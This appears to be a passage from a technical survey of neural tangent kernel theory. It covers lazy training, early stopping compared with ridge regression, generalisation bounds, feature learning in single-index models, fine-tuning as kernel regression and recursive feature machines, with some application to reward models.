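Gradient flow on the toy network has an exact solution. By the time the network fits a target y, its kernel has moved from 2 to 2√(1 + y²/m). For a target of 1, the final kernel is 2.45 with 2 units, 2.01 with 100 and 2.0001 with 10,000. Each weight changes by about 5% with 100 units and 0.5% with 10,000. These small changes are enough to fit the target because they all push the output in the same direction.

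Width alone doesn't determine whether the kernel stays nearly constant during training. With 100 units and a target of 10, the toy kernel rises from 2 to 2.83, because the weights have to move much further. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2019 that multiplying a model's output by a large constant has the same effect as extra width, since the weights then need to move less. They called training in which the weights barely move lazy training. Lavie and colleagues describe the condition as a relation between the initialisation scale, the learning rate and the width.

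A realistic network has no exact solution, so the proof has to bound how far the kernel moves during training. A simple version of the proof uses a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, inputs of norm 1, outgoing weights fixed at +1 or −1, and an output divided by √m. Gradient flow trains only the incoming weights, which start as standard Gaussian draws. Let μ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of K/n at the start of training.

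1. Assume that the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ_min/2. The residuals then shrink at least as fast as e^(−μ_min t/2).
2. The incoming weights of any one unit move at a speed of at most the typical residual divided by √m. Because the residuals shrink exponentially, the total distance R is at most 2r₀/(μ_min √m), where r₀ is the root-mean-square residual at the start.
3. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so the kernel changes only when a unit switches on or off for some input. A movement of R can switch only units that started within R of their threshold, which is a fraction of at most about 0.8R. Each kernel entry involves two inputs, so it changes by at most about 1.6R, and so does the smallest eigenvalue of K/n.
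4. If m is large enough that 1.6R is below μ_min/2, the eigenvalue can't fall as far as μ_min/2.

The argument assumes a stable kernel to prove that the kernel is stable, but it is not circular. The assumption holds at time zero, when the eigenvalue is strictly above the limit. If the assumption ever failed, there would be a first time at which it failed. The steps of the argument hold up to that time, and they show that the eigenvalue is still above the limit, which is a contradiction.

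This proof needs an enormous width. With r₀ = 1, the condition in step 4 becomes m > 41/μ_min⁴. The eigenvalues of K add up to about n/2, so μ_min is at most about 1/(2n) even for ideal data, and m must exceed about 650n⁴. For 1,000 examples that is 6.6 × 10¹⁴ units. By comparison, the hidden states of the Gemma 3 model from the introduction have 5,376 numbers. The first published proof for this kind of network, by Simon Du and colleagues in 2018, needed an even larger width, which grew as n⁶ divided by the fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of K.

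Later proofs work for much smaller networks. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi showed in 2019 that, for networks with one hidden layer and well-spread inputs, gradient descent finds a perfect fit close to its starting point once the total number of weights is of order n². A reward model with 10 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons has about n² weights, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it has many layers and its inputs are not well spread. A perfect fit near the start is also a weaker result than agreement with kernel regression on new inputs.

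These widths are sufficient conditions, so a narrower network may still be lazy. Lavie and colleagues say that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and the next section covers the evidence.

### Early stopping compared with ridge

Stopping gradient descent before the residuals vanish limits overfitting, much as the ridge penalty does. By time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of the labels' component along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ). The table uses t = 10 and λ = 0.1.

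| Eigenvalue μ | Early stopping | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The stopping time t behaves like 1/λ in ridge regression. Along weak directions, early stopping and ridge with λ = 1/t both keep a fraction of about μt. Early stopping always keeps more, but the difference never exceeds 0.21 and is largest when μt is about 2.5.

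The overall errors are close too. In the two-feature example with 20 training examples, gradient flow stopped at t = 10 has an expected error of 0.059, compared with 0.058 for ridge at λ = 0.1. Gradient flow has less bias because it recovers the strong feature completely, and more variance because its effective dimension is 1.01 instead of 0.83.

Early stopping has one theoretical advantage over ridge regression. Its bias along each direction decays as e^(−μt), faster than any power of 1/(μt). Under a source condition with exponent c, the squared bias is therefore at most of order t^(−c) for every c, whereas the known bound for ridge stops improving at c = 2.

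Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, study how a ridge penalty and early stopping affect the shape of the fitted function. Their networks have a one-dimensional input and a single hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and only the last layer is trained. A ridge penalty on the last layer then amounts to a penalty on the second derivative of the fitted function, so it favours curves that bend little. With least squares and no penalty, gradient descent from near zero converges to the smoothest curve through all the points as the number of units grows. Stopping early gives a smoothing spline, which is a smooth curve that passes near the points without going through them. Because the hidden layer is fixed by design, the analysis needs no argument about lazy training, but it also doesn't show what happens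 when that layer learns.

### Which penalty corresponds to ridge

In the linearised network, the weights that ridge should penalise are θ − θ₀. The exact counterpart of ridge is therefore a penalty on the distance from the initial weights, λ‖θ − θ₀‖². With this penalty the linearised network converges to

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

which is kernel ridge regression on the gap between the labels and the initial outputs. Wei Hu, Zhiyuan Li and Dingli Yu used this in 2020 to prove that a wide network trained on noisy labels with a distance penalty can have a small error against the clean labels.

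In practice, engineers usually apply weight decay, which penalises ‖θ‖² and so pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values. The difference is large in a wide network. A million weights drawn from a standard Gaussian form a vector of length about 1,000, while the distance they have to move to fit the data doesn't grow with the width. Weight decay therefore pulls the weights much further than fitting the data does.

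In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output by cᴸ and the NTK by c^(2(L−1)). If the network is very wide, weight decay of strength λ multiplies the initial weights by about e^(−λt), and so multiplies the NTK by about e^(−2(L−1)λt). At λ = 0.1 and t = 10, the kernel falls to 14% of its initial size with two layers and to 2% with three. The kernel doesn't stay constant, however wide the network is. Once the initial weights have mostly decayed, the changes due to the data are no longer small by comparison, and an expansion around θ₀ doesn't describe the network.

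With weight decay, the linearised formula still gives kernel ridge regression, with a different offset in place of f₀. But this solution is so far from θ₀ that the formula is no longer a good approximation there, a problem we could not detect from the formula alone.

Zixiang Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks with one hidden layer can still behave like a kernel method under weight decay if the engineer scales up the output and adds noise to the gradient steps. Individual weights then change a lot, but their overall distribution stays close to the initial one, and the kernel depends only on that distribution.

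### Bounds on new data

Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues proved the best-known generalisation bound of this kind in 2019. They trained the incoming weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as in the proof above, starting from small random values. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The loss used for testing lies between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the expected loss on new data from the same source is at most

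√(2yᵀK⁻¹y / n)

plus a term of order √(log n / n), if we treat the smallest eigenvalue and the confidence level as fixed. The required width is a polynomial in n, in the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of K and in the inverse of the allowed failure probability.

yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared distance the weights must move to fit the labels. If the distance is short, training could have reached only a limited set of functions, which can't fit many chance patterns. An engineer can calculate yᵀK⁻¹y from the inputs and labels before training.

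Two extreme cases show how much the bound depends on the labels:

- If the label is a linear function of the input with a weight vector of length 1, yᵀK⁻¹y is at most 4 for any n. This is because the kernel equals a quarter of the ordinary inner product plus another valid kernel. With 10,000 examples the main term of the bound is at most 0.028.
- If the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1, yᵀK⁻¹y averages at least 2n. The main term is then about 2 or more, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

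Noisy labels fall between these cases. Independent noise of variance σ² adds at least 2nσ² to yᵀK⁻¹y on average, so the bound can't fall below about 2σ, however much data there is. This is because the bound applies to networks trained until they fit every label, including the wrong ones. Reward models learn from noisy judgements, so a useful guarantee for them needs early stopping or the distance penalty.

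With suitable early stopping or the distance penalty, the optimal rates of Caponnetto and De Vito apply in the limit of infinite width, with the NTK as the kernel. For ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the capacity exponent b is d/(d − 1), which is close to 1 unless d is small. With d = 10 and a source exponent c just above 1, the error falls as about n^(−0.53), so reducing it tenfold takes about 80 times as much data. This rate requires the target function to have about d/2 derivatives. A language model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so few realistic targets would be that smooth, and the guaranteed rates for rougher targets are much slower.

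The stability bound and the leave-one-out identity also carry over with the NTK as the kernel. But a network of finite width makes different predictions from kernel regression, and any guarantee for the network has to include this difference. Zhao (2026) adds in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem in the lazy regime may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features.

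### How depth changes the kernel

Jacot and colleagues proved their limit for a fixed number of layers as the widths go to infinity. If depth grows with width, the limit can fail. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite work showing that when a network is deep relative to its width, the NTK at initialisation varies across random starts by more than its average value. The engineer then doesn't know in advance which kernel the network will use.

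Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach proved in 2021 that, for ReLU networks much wider than they are deep and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the kernel can learn the same class of functions at every fixed depth. The exponent b is therefore the same too, and the guaranteed rates are no better for a deep network than for one with a single hidden layer.

The kernel of a very deep ReLU network is useless for predicting labels on new inputs. Suppose the kernel is rescaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. With one hidden layer, the formula of St-Arnaud and colleagues gives a similarity of 0.84 for two inputs whose cosine is 0.9, and 0.16 for two perpendicular inputs. As the number of layers grows, the similarity between any two different inputs approaches 0.25. Kernel regression with this limiting kernel fits the training labels exactly but gives every new input the same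 prediction, n/(n + 3) times the average training label, where n is the number of training examples.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that engineers can avoid this collapse by choosing the depth and stopping time to suit the dataset. Their theorem requires the number of layers to be at most of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two most similar training inputs after one hidden layer. Training must also stop well before it would fit the weakest eigendirection. Under these conditions, the predictions still differ between inputs and stay bounded.

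This guarantee is much weaker than those for ridge, because the theorem allows the size of the prediction operator to grow in proportion to n and doesn't bound the error on new data. Stopping early is still sound advice, particularly for preference data. Two nearly identical answers to the same prompt can get different labels, and a model trained to convergence needs very large changes in its weights to separate them.

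In the same paper, St-Arnaud and colleagues also question the usual view that wide networks in the kernel regime learn no features. They trained a ReLU network on text at two widths. With 10,000 units per layer, the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9, and the largest movement of any single unit was 0.10. With 30,000 units, these distances were 10.6 and 0.14. They conclude that the layer moves as a whole even though individual units barely move. The single-unit result fits the theory poorly, because the movement of a single unit should shrink as the width grows, and here it increased. With only two widths, the experiment doesn't show what happens in the limit.

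They also prove that the inner product between the hidden layers for two inputs changes during training, even at infinite width. The kernel can still be constant because this change has a fixed size while the inner product grows in proportion to the width, so the relative change goes to zero. The layer moves enough to fit the labels without altering which inputs the network treats as similar.

### Reward and value learning

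Theorists studying preference learning and reinforcement learning often assume the kernel regime so they can apply linear tools to neural networks. The assumption is usually a condition of the theorem, and it's worth checking which network it covers.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider an assistant that sees what a user writes but not the user's goals or beliefs. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities after every observation, using one learned model of how the hidden state changes and another of how it produces observations. A reward model scores whole interactions based on these probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model links the scores to people's preferences. Errors in the two learned models distort the probabilities and therefore the estimated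 reward.

The paper's main results use simple log-linear models. An extension replaces these with two ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer. It holds only when both networks stay close to their first-order expansions around the initial weights, which the paper calls a linearisation event. This event has a high probability, and the linearisation errors vanish as the width grows. At finite width, these errors enter the bound at every step of the interaction, multiplied by up to 1/(1 − α), where α measures how slowly the assistant's probabilities recover from a mistake.

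In a four-state example from the paper, α is 0.88, so the multiplying factor is about 8. If a neural model had the same α, a linearisation error of 0.01 in the observation network alone would add about 0.17 to the bound on the error in the probabilities, which range from 0 to 1.

The theorem also assumes that both the learned weights and the true weights lie in the neighbourhood where the expansion is accurate, so some network close to the random start must describe the user exactly. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that their training method gets close to the true parameters for the log-linear models, but they don't prove this for the networks. Their reward is always a linear function of known features, so the theorem does not cover the neural reward models that developers use. They describe a wide neural network as a plausible extension, with the approximation error added to the bound.

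In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used the NTK to analyse value functions, which estimate the total future reward of an action. Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu proved in 2020 that the error of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to make this estimate, falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps if the network is wide enough. Their proof doesn't need independent examples, which matters because a learning agent produces its own data.

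*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) derives an exact formula for training in deep Q-learning. Unlike in ordinary regression, the data arrive in changing batches and the labels depend on the network's own estimates, because the target for an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep Q-learning computes these targets from an older, frozen copy of the network. While the batch and the frozen copy stay fixed, so do the targets, and the exponential formula for squared loss applies. The full solution joins the solutions for these periods in sequence.

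The kernel stays constant at infinite width even though the data change, so the formula still holds when the inputs shift. But the shift means training no longer leads to a unique solution. The final value function depends on the choice and order of the batches, so two runs that see the same data in a different order can produce different ones. The formula also assumes that every action has a predictable result, which is not true of a conversation with a person.

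St-Arnaud and colleagues test the method on a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The training loss jumps when new data arrive and quickly falls back to nearly zero. The formula replaced the neural network in this test, so the result supports the formula's stability but doesn't show that a network of realistic width would follow it. They also use the formula to search for promising actions to explore, which raised the average score of their better-performing algorithm from 0.74 to 1.02 after 1,000 learning steps. The standard deviations were above 0.2, so the gain is suggestive at most.

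## What changes when a network learns its own features

Outside the lazy regime, a network's features change as it learns, and the kernel changes with them. The ridge theorems still hold for kernel regression with the initial kernel, but that regression may predict very differently from the trained network.

### Why the theorems describe another predictor

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when the kernel is frozen, nothing happening inside the network during training affects how its predictions evolve. When the kernel changes during training, the final prediction is the sum of many small updates, each made with a different kernel, and no formula based on the initial kernel gives that sum.

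Freezing the features at the end of training and applying the ridge theorems to the last layer does not restore the guarantees, because the labels have already shaped the features. Suppose 100 examples have random labels of +1 or −1, and a training procedure picks, out of 10,000 random ±1 features, the one that agrees best with the labels. That feature's correlation with the labels is typically about 0.4. A least-squares fit on it has a training error of 0.84, and the leave-one-out identity gives 0.86. The true error on new data is 1.16, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

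The leave-one-out identity is exact for refits that use the same feature, but the procedure might have picked a different feature without the left-out example. An engineer who computes a leave-one-out error from the last layer of a reward model trained end to end makes the same mistake of treating the features as fixed.

### Targets that depend on one direction

To compare networks with kernels, theorists often use the single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction:

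y = g(u·x) + noise.

Here x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, u is an unknown vector of length 1, and g is a function of one variable. In a multi-index model the label depends on a few directions instead of one.

The difficulty of finding u depends on the shape of g. Any reasonable g is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian input. With z = u·x, the first four after the constant are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree among the nonconstant polynomials with nonzero weight. It is 1 for g = z and 2 for g = z². It is also 1 for g = z³, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z includes a linear term. It is 3 for g = z³ − 3z.

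### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

A kernel is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged. The NTK of a wide fully connected network has this property because rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the incoming weights, and the weights' initial Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. Before training, such a kernel therefore treats u the same as every other direction. The resulting disadvantage is easiest to calculate for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which is close to the Gaussian case when d is large.

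1. Split the target into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The functions of degree k on the sphere form a space of N dimensions, where N is about dᵏ/k!.
2. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The degree-k parts of these functions span at most n of the N dimensions.
3. That span depends only on the training inputs, which contain no information about u. By symmetry, no u is easier than any other, so on average the span contains at most a fraction n/N of the target's degree-k part.
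4. At least a fraction 1 − n/N of that part therefore remains unlearned on average, whatever weights the method chooses.

With d = 100, N is 5,049 for degree 2, 171,600 for degree 3 and about 4.4 million for degree 4. To learn half of a degree-4 part, kernel regression needs at least 2.2 million examples, though u consists of only 100 numbers. Tuning the ridge penalty or the stopping time can't lower this minimum, because both only change the weights in the sum.

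Published versions of this bound hold for single draws of the data as well as on average. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that the error stays above a constant, with probability at least one half, if n is below dᵏ divided by (8k)^(3k+1)(ln d)^(k+2). These constants are so conservative that for k = 4 the threshold is less than one example until d reaches several million. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) applies a related bound by Ghorbani and others to Gaussian inputs.

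### How gradient descent finds the direction

A hidden unit can turn its incoming weights towards the hidden direction u. Let w be those weights, rescaled to length 1, and let m = w·u be their overlap with u. With random initial weights, m is about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

If the information exponent is k, the average gradient increases m with a strength of about mᵏ⁻¹. At the starting value m = 1/√d, this strength is about 1 for k = 1, but only about 0.00003 for k = 4 and d = 1,000. Each example also adds noise in all d directions, which turns w away from u. Ignoring constants, one example with step size η raises m by about ηmᵏ⁻¹, and its noise lowers m by about η²dm. So m grows only if η is below about mᵏ⁻²/d, and doubling m takes about d/m^(2(k−2)) examples. At m = 1/√d this is about dᵏ⁻¹.

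This search uses most of the data when k is 3 or more. Once m is no longer small, the push is strong and w quickly lines up with u, a stage that *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) calls "descending". The network then only has to fit g, a function of one variable.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) introduced the information exponent and proved matching upper and lower bounds for training that uses each example once and rescales the weights at every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of about dᵏ⁻¹ steps for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without the rescaling, too.

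Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, reduced the number of examples needed to about d^(k/2) by training on a smoothed loss. Using each batch more than once can reduce it further. The first step moves the weights in proportion to the label y, so the gradient of a second step on the same example also depends on y². For g = z³ − 3z, y² has a degree-2 part, so the effective exponent falls from 3 to 2. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that, with suitable settings, reusing batches needs only about d examples for any polynomial g, up to logarithmic factors.

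The table gives the order of magnitude, without constants or logarithmic factors, for g = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which has degree 4 and information exponent 4.

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | d⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, each example used once | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient descent with reused batches | d | 1,000 |

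The number of examples a kernel needs depends on the highest degree in g, while the number a network needs depends on the lowest. If we add z to this g, the information exponent drops to 1 and a network can find u with about d examples, but the kernel still needs d⁴ to learn the rest. With several layers the gap can be even larger. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) constructs targets of degree 2^(L−1) by combining simple functions over L layers. The paper's network learns them from a number of examples polynomial in d, which no kernel method can do.

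These results assume Gaussian or similarly regular inputs and independent examples. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the information exponent is no longer a good measure of difficulty when a learner chooses its own inputs. This matters for single-index analyses of reward models because the policy generates the data.

Some generalisation bounds use the kernel as it changes during training instead of the initial kernel. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives one for a single-index target. Its bound on the gap between training and test error goes to zero at about d^(k/2+2) examples, whereas a bound for the same problem without feature learning stays constant. But an engineer can't calculate such a bound before training, as they could yᵀK⁻¹y, because the way the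 kernel changes depends on the labels.

### A classification example

Cross-entropy classifiers show a similar gap. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, construct a distribution in which only two of the d coordinates carry any information:

- For half of the examples the label is +1, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is 0.
- For the other half the label is −1, the first coordinate is 0, and the second is +1 or −1 at random.
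- All the other coordinates are random ±1 noise.

No linear classifier can separate the classes, but |x₁| − |x₂| equals the label. A ReLU network can compute this function with only four hidden units.

Wei and colleagues compare a regularised network with classifiers built from the NTK. The network minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. Its error rate is at most of order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough to reach any fixed error rate. With high probability, every classifier that the NTK can build from the training data has an error rate above a positive constant for every n up to d². With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the network's bound is 0.1 times a constant, while the NTK's lower bound still applies.

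The proof for the network uses its margin, which is the smallest amount by which it gets a training example right, divided by a measure of the size of its weights. The four-unit network has the same margin for every d. Wei and colleagues show that the lowest-loss network has the largest margin of any network with its architecture, and by a standard theorem, a large margin implies a low error rate.

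The proof for the kernel shows that any function in the span of a limited training set must rely heavily on random features instead of the few informative ones. A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. The inner product of two examples has an informative part of −1, 0 or 1 and a noise part of typical size √d, which is about 32 for d = 1,000. The informative part averages zero within each class, so the kernel has to use its square. That square is 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise, while the square of the noise varies by about 1,400. An unweighted sum over n examples has a signal of n/2 and noise of about 1,400√n, so the signal exceeds the noise only above about 8 million examples, or 8d².

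The theorem concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the optimum in a polynomial number of steps, but their proof requires infinite width and smoothness conditions that ReLU networks don't fully meet.

### How far real networks depart from their kernels

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that regression with the exact NTK of a convolutional network reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The corresponding finite network, without extras such as batch normalisation, was only about 6 points more accurate. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which NTKs often beat finite networks, though conventional convolutional networks usually beat the NTKs. Feature learning was therefore not always an advantage, even on real data.

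Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the kernel changed. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the change directly for three convolutional networks (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) on two image datasets. It used the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel tables treated as vectors. For example, if two inputs start with a similarity of 0 and end with 0.5, while each keeps a similarity of 1 with itself, the distance is 0.11. The distance ignores overall scale, so it understates some changes.

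In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, the kernel changed rapidly for about the first 2,000 training steps, then kept changing more slowly within a narrow cone around its new position. In 2020, Stanislav Fort and colleagues had instead hypothesised that networks enter the lazy regime after this early period.

Later changes in the kernel still improved the network. Zhou and colleagues trained networks normally up to some step, replaced them with their linear approximations, and continued training to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even after step 2,000. They also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing with no separate phases.

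*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) found a steadier kernel in a vision transformer. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 of 800 epochs (full passes through the data) and looked almost constant after about 200. But the measurement covers only ten training points and gives little evidence about similarities between training data and new inputs. Even if a kernel settles, the labels have already influenced it, so the selection problem from the 10,000-feature example remains.

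Theorems for the lazy regime don't automatically extend to networks that learn their own features. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds for transformers that stay close to their initial weights, and states that these bounds don't cover longer training in which the weights move substantially. The kernel may then align with the target, letting the network learn faster than the bounds predict.

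### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Reward models and many safety classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so fine-tuning may need only small changes to the weights. The kernel approximation could therefore be more accurate for them than for networks trained from scratch. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the linear approximation for language models.

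Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that earlier experiments by Malladi and others found kernel behaviour in some cases of fine-tuning but not all. They propose enforcing this behaviour with a distance penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. For squared loss, they bound how far the weights can move by a quantity proportional to 1/λ. They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but that bound grows with training time.

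They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only small low-rank additions to selected weight matrices. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). The output gap in the table is the distance between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation.

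| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight movement | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

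A moderate penalty keeps the weights closer to their starting values with little loss of accuracy. The evidence that the fine-tuned network behaves like a linear model is weaker. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 or 1 gives a larger gap between the two models' outputs than no penalty at all. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, of 0.54 without a penalty and still 0.43 with λ = 10. If these are averages per sentence in natural-log units, 0.54 is about the difference between a prediction of 96% and one of 50%. The two models may still agree on most labels, but a guarantee for the linear model wouldn't transfer to the fine-tuned model's probabilities.

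The kernel computed before training can still be informative. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on 32 examples per task and divided its largest eigenvalue by its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. When they tuned the same two layers on four tasks, the tasks with larger ratios had higher evaluation losses. The ratio was much less useful for choosing which weights to tune within a task. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

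### Targets that gain little from feature learning

For some targets, learned features add almost nothing. In *The Smoking Gun*, Braun, Kohler and colleagues (2021) study networks with one hidden layer and a target whose Fourier transform decays quickly, meaning it has little rapid variation. With suitable random starting weights, gradient descent reaches an error of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

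Their proof relies only on adjusting the outer weights. They therefore drew the inner weights at random, kept them fixed and fitted the outer weights by linear least squares, which has an exact solution. This method, which they call "representation guessing", has the same rate, takes much less time to compute and did better in their simulations than a standard network trained by gradient descent. They also prove that, when d is large, no method can have a much better rate over this whole class of targets.

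The result is consistent with the single-index bounds. Braun and colleagues' rate holds for fixed d and omits factors that depend on d, whereas the kernel's disadvantage appears as d grows. Their condition on the target also becomes stricter as d increases, essentially requiring smoother functions.

A kernel can also do well if its architecture matches the task. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the usual steep growth in data requirements when the target depends only on small neighbourhoods of the input. The kernel of a convolutional network is not rotation-invariant, so the dimension count above doesn't apply in the same way.

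### Recursive feature machines

Feature learning doesn't require gradient descent on a network. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed recursive feature machines, which alternate kernel ridge regression with an update of the kernel. They started from an observation that *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes. In trained networks, the directions in which the output changes most are closely correlated with the directions that the weights emphasise.

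The algorithm uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix M, such as

k_M(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖_M / L), where ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv)

and L is a fixed width. It runs as follows:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary kernel.
2. Compute the ridge coefficients a = (K_M + nλI)⁻¹y and the predictor f(x) = k_M(x)ᵀa.
3. Compute the average over the training inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, the average gradient outer product.
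4. Set M to a power of this matrix, usually its square root, and return to step 2 for a chosen number of rounds.

Suppose the target is x₁² and the inputs have two independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The true gradient is (2x₁, 0), so the average gradient outer product is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0. M is its square root, so it multiplies squared differences in x₁ by 2 and those in x₂ by 0. The next fit therefore treats examples with similar values of x₁ as neighbours, whatever their x₂. In practice the fitted gradients are noisy, so the weight on x₂ shrinks over several rounds instead of dropping to 0 at once.

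*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first round can help even when its predictions are poor. With about d^(p+δ) examples, for δ between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns mainly the parts of the target up to degree p. If those parts involve all the relevant directions, the fitted function's gradients can be used to find them. For the target z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3) with d = 100, about 1,000 examples can be enough to find the direction, while accurate prediction with the original kernel takes about 100 million, again ignoring constants. Without the linear term, finding the direction no longer takes fewer examples than accurate prediction, because the direction first appears at degree 4.

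The theorem assumes inputs with random ±1 coordinates, a polynomial target, and relevant directions that don't concentrate on a few coordinates. It covers the gradient matrix from one ordinary kernel fit, but the evidence that further rounds improve the predictions is experimental.

Among standard datasets, recursive feature machines have done best on tables of numbers and categories. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported the highest average accuracy among the methods they compared on 121 tabular classification datasets. In 2025 Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues combined the method with a tree that splits large datasets into smaller ones. They reported the best overall results among 32 methods on 100 regression datasets, and results close to the best on 200 classification datasets. Neural networks still have an advantage on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026)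 proposes a modified version of the method to close that gap.

The exact solution also limits the size of the training set. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) describes kernel ridge regression as generally fast below 70,000 examples. At that size the similarity table has 4.9 billion entries, and the algorithm rebuilds it every round.

Two ridge guarantees still hold. Each round has a unique solution, and the procedure has no random start, so its result is reproducible. The leave-one-out identity and the stability bound don't cover the full procedure, because M depends on all the labels. The method is also used to probe language models' activations, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends it where the label depends non-linearly on a few directions.

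### When pretrained features help a linear fit

Features learned on one task can make a second task almost linear, or leave out what the second task needs. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) calculates the effect exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear units. The source and target tasks have true weight vectors β_s and β_t, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The network starts from very small weights and trains on unlimited source data. All layers but the last are then frozen, and the last layer is refitted to n examples of the target task.

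After pretraining, every feature is a multiple of β_s·x, because the source task needed nothing else. The refit can only rescale this one number, so it can't represent the part of β_t at right angles to β_s. Its expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The first term is the missing part, which more target data cannot reduce. The second is the error from estimating one number from n examples, where the missing part acts as extra noise.

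The table compares this error with the error of a network trained from scratch on the target data alone, which converges to the minimum-norm solution. The table uses d = 500 and σ = 0.2.

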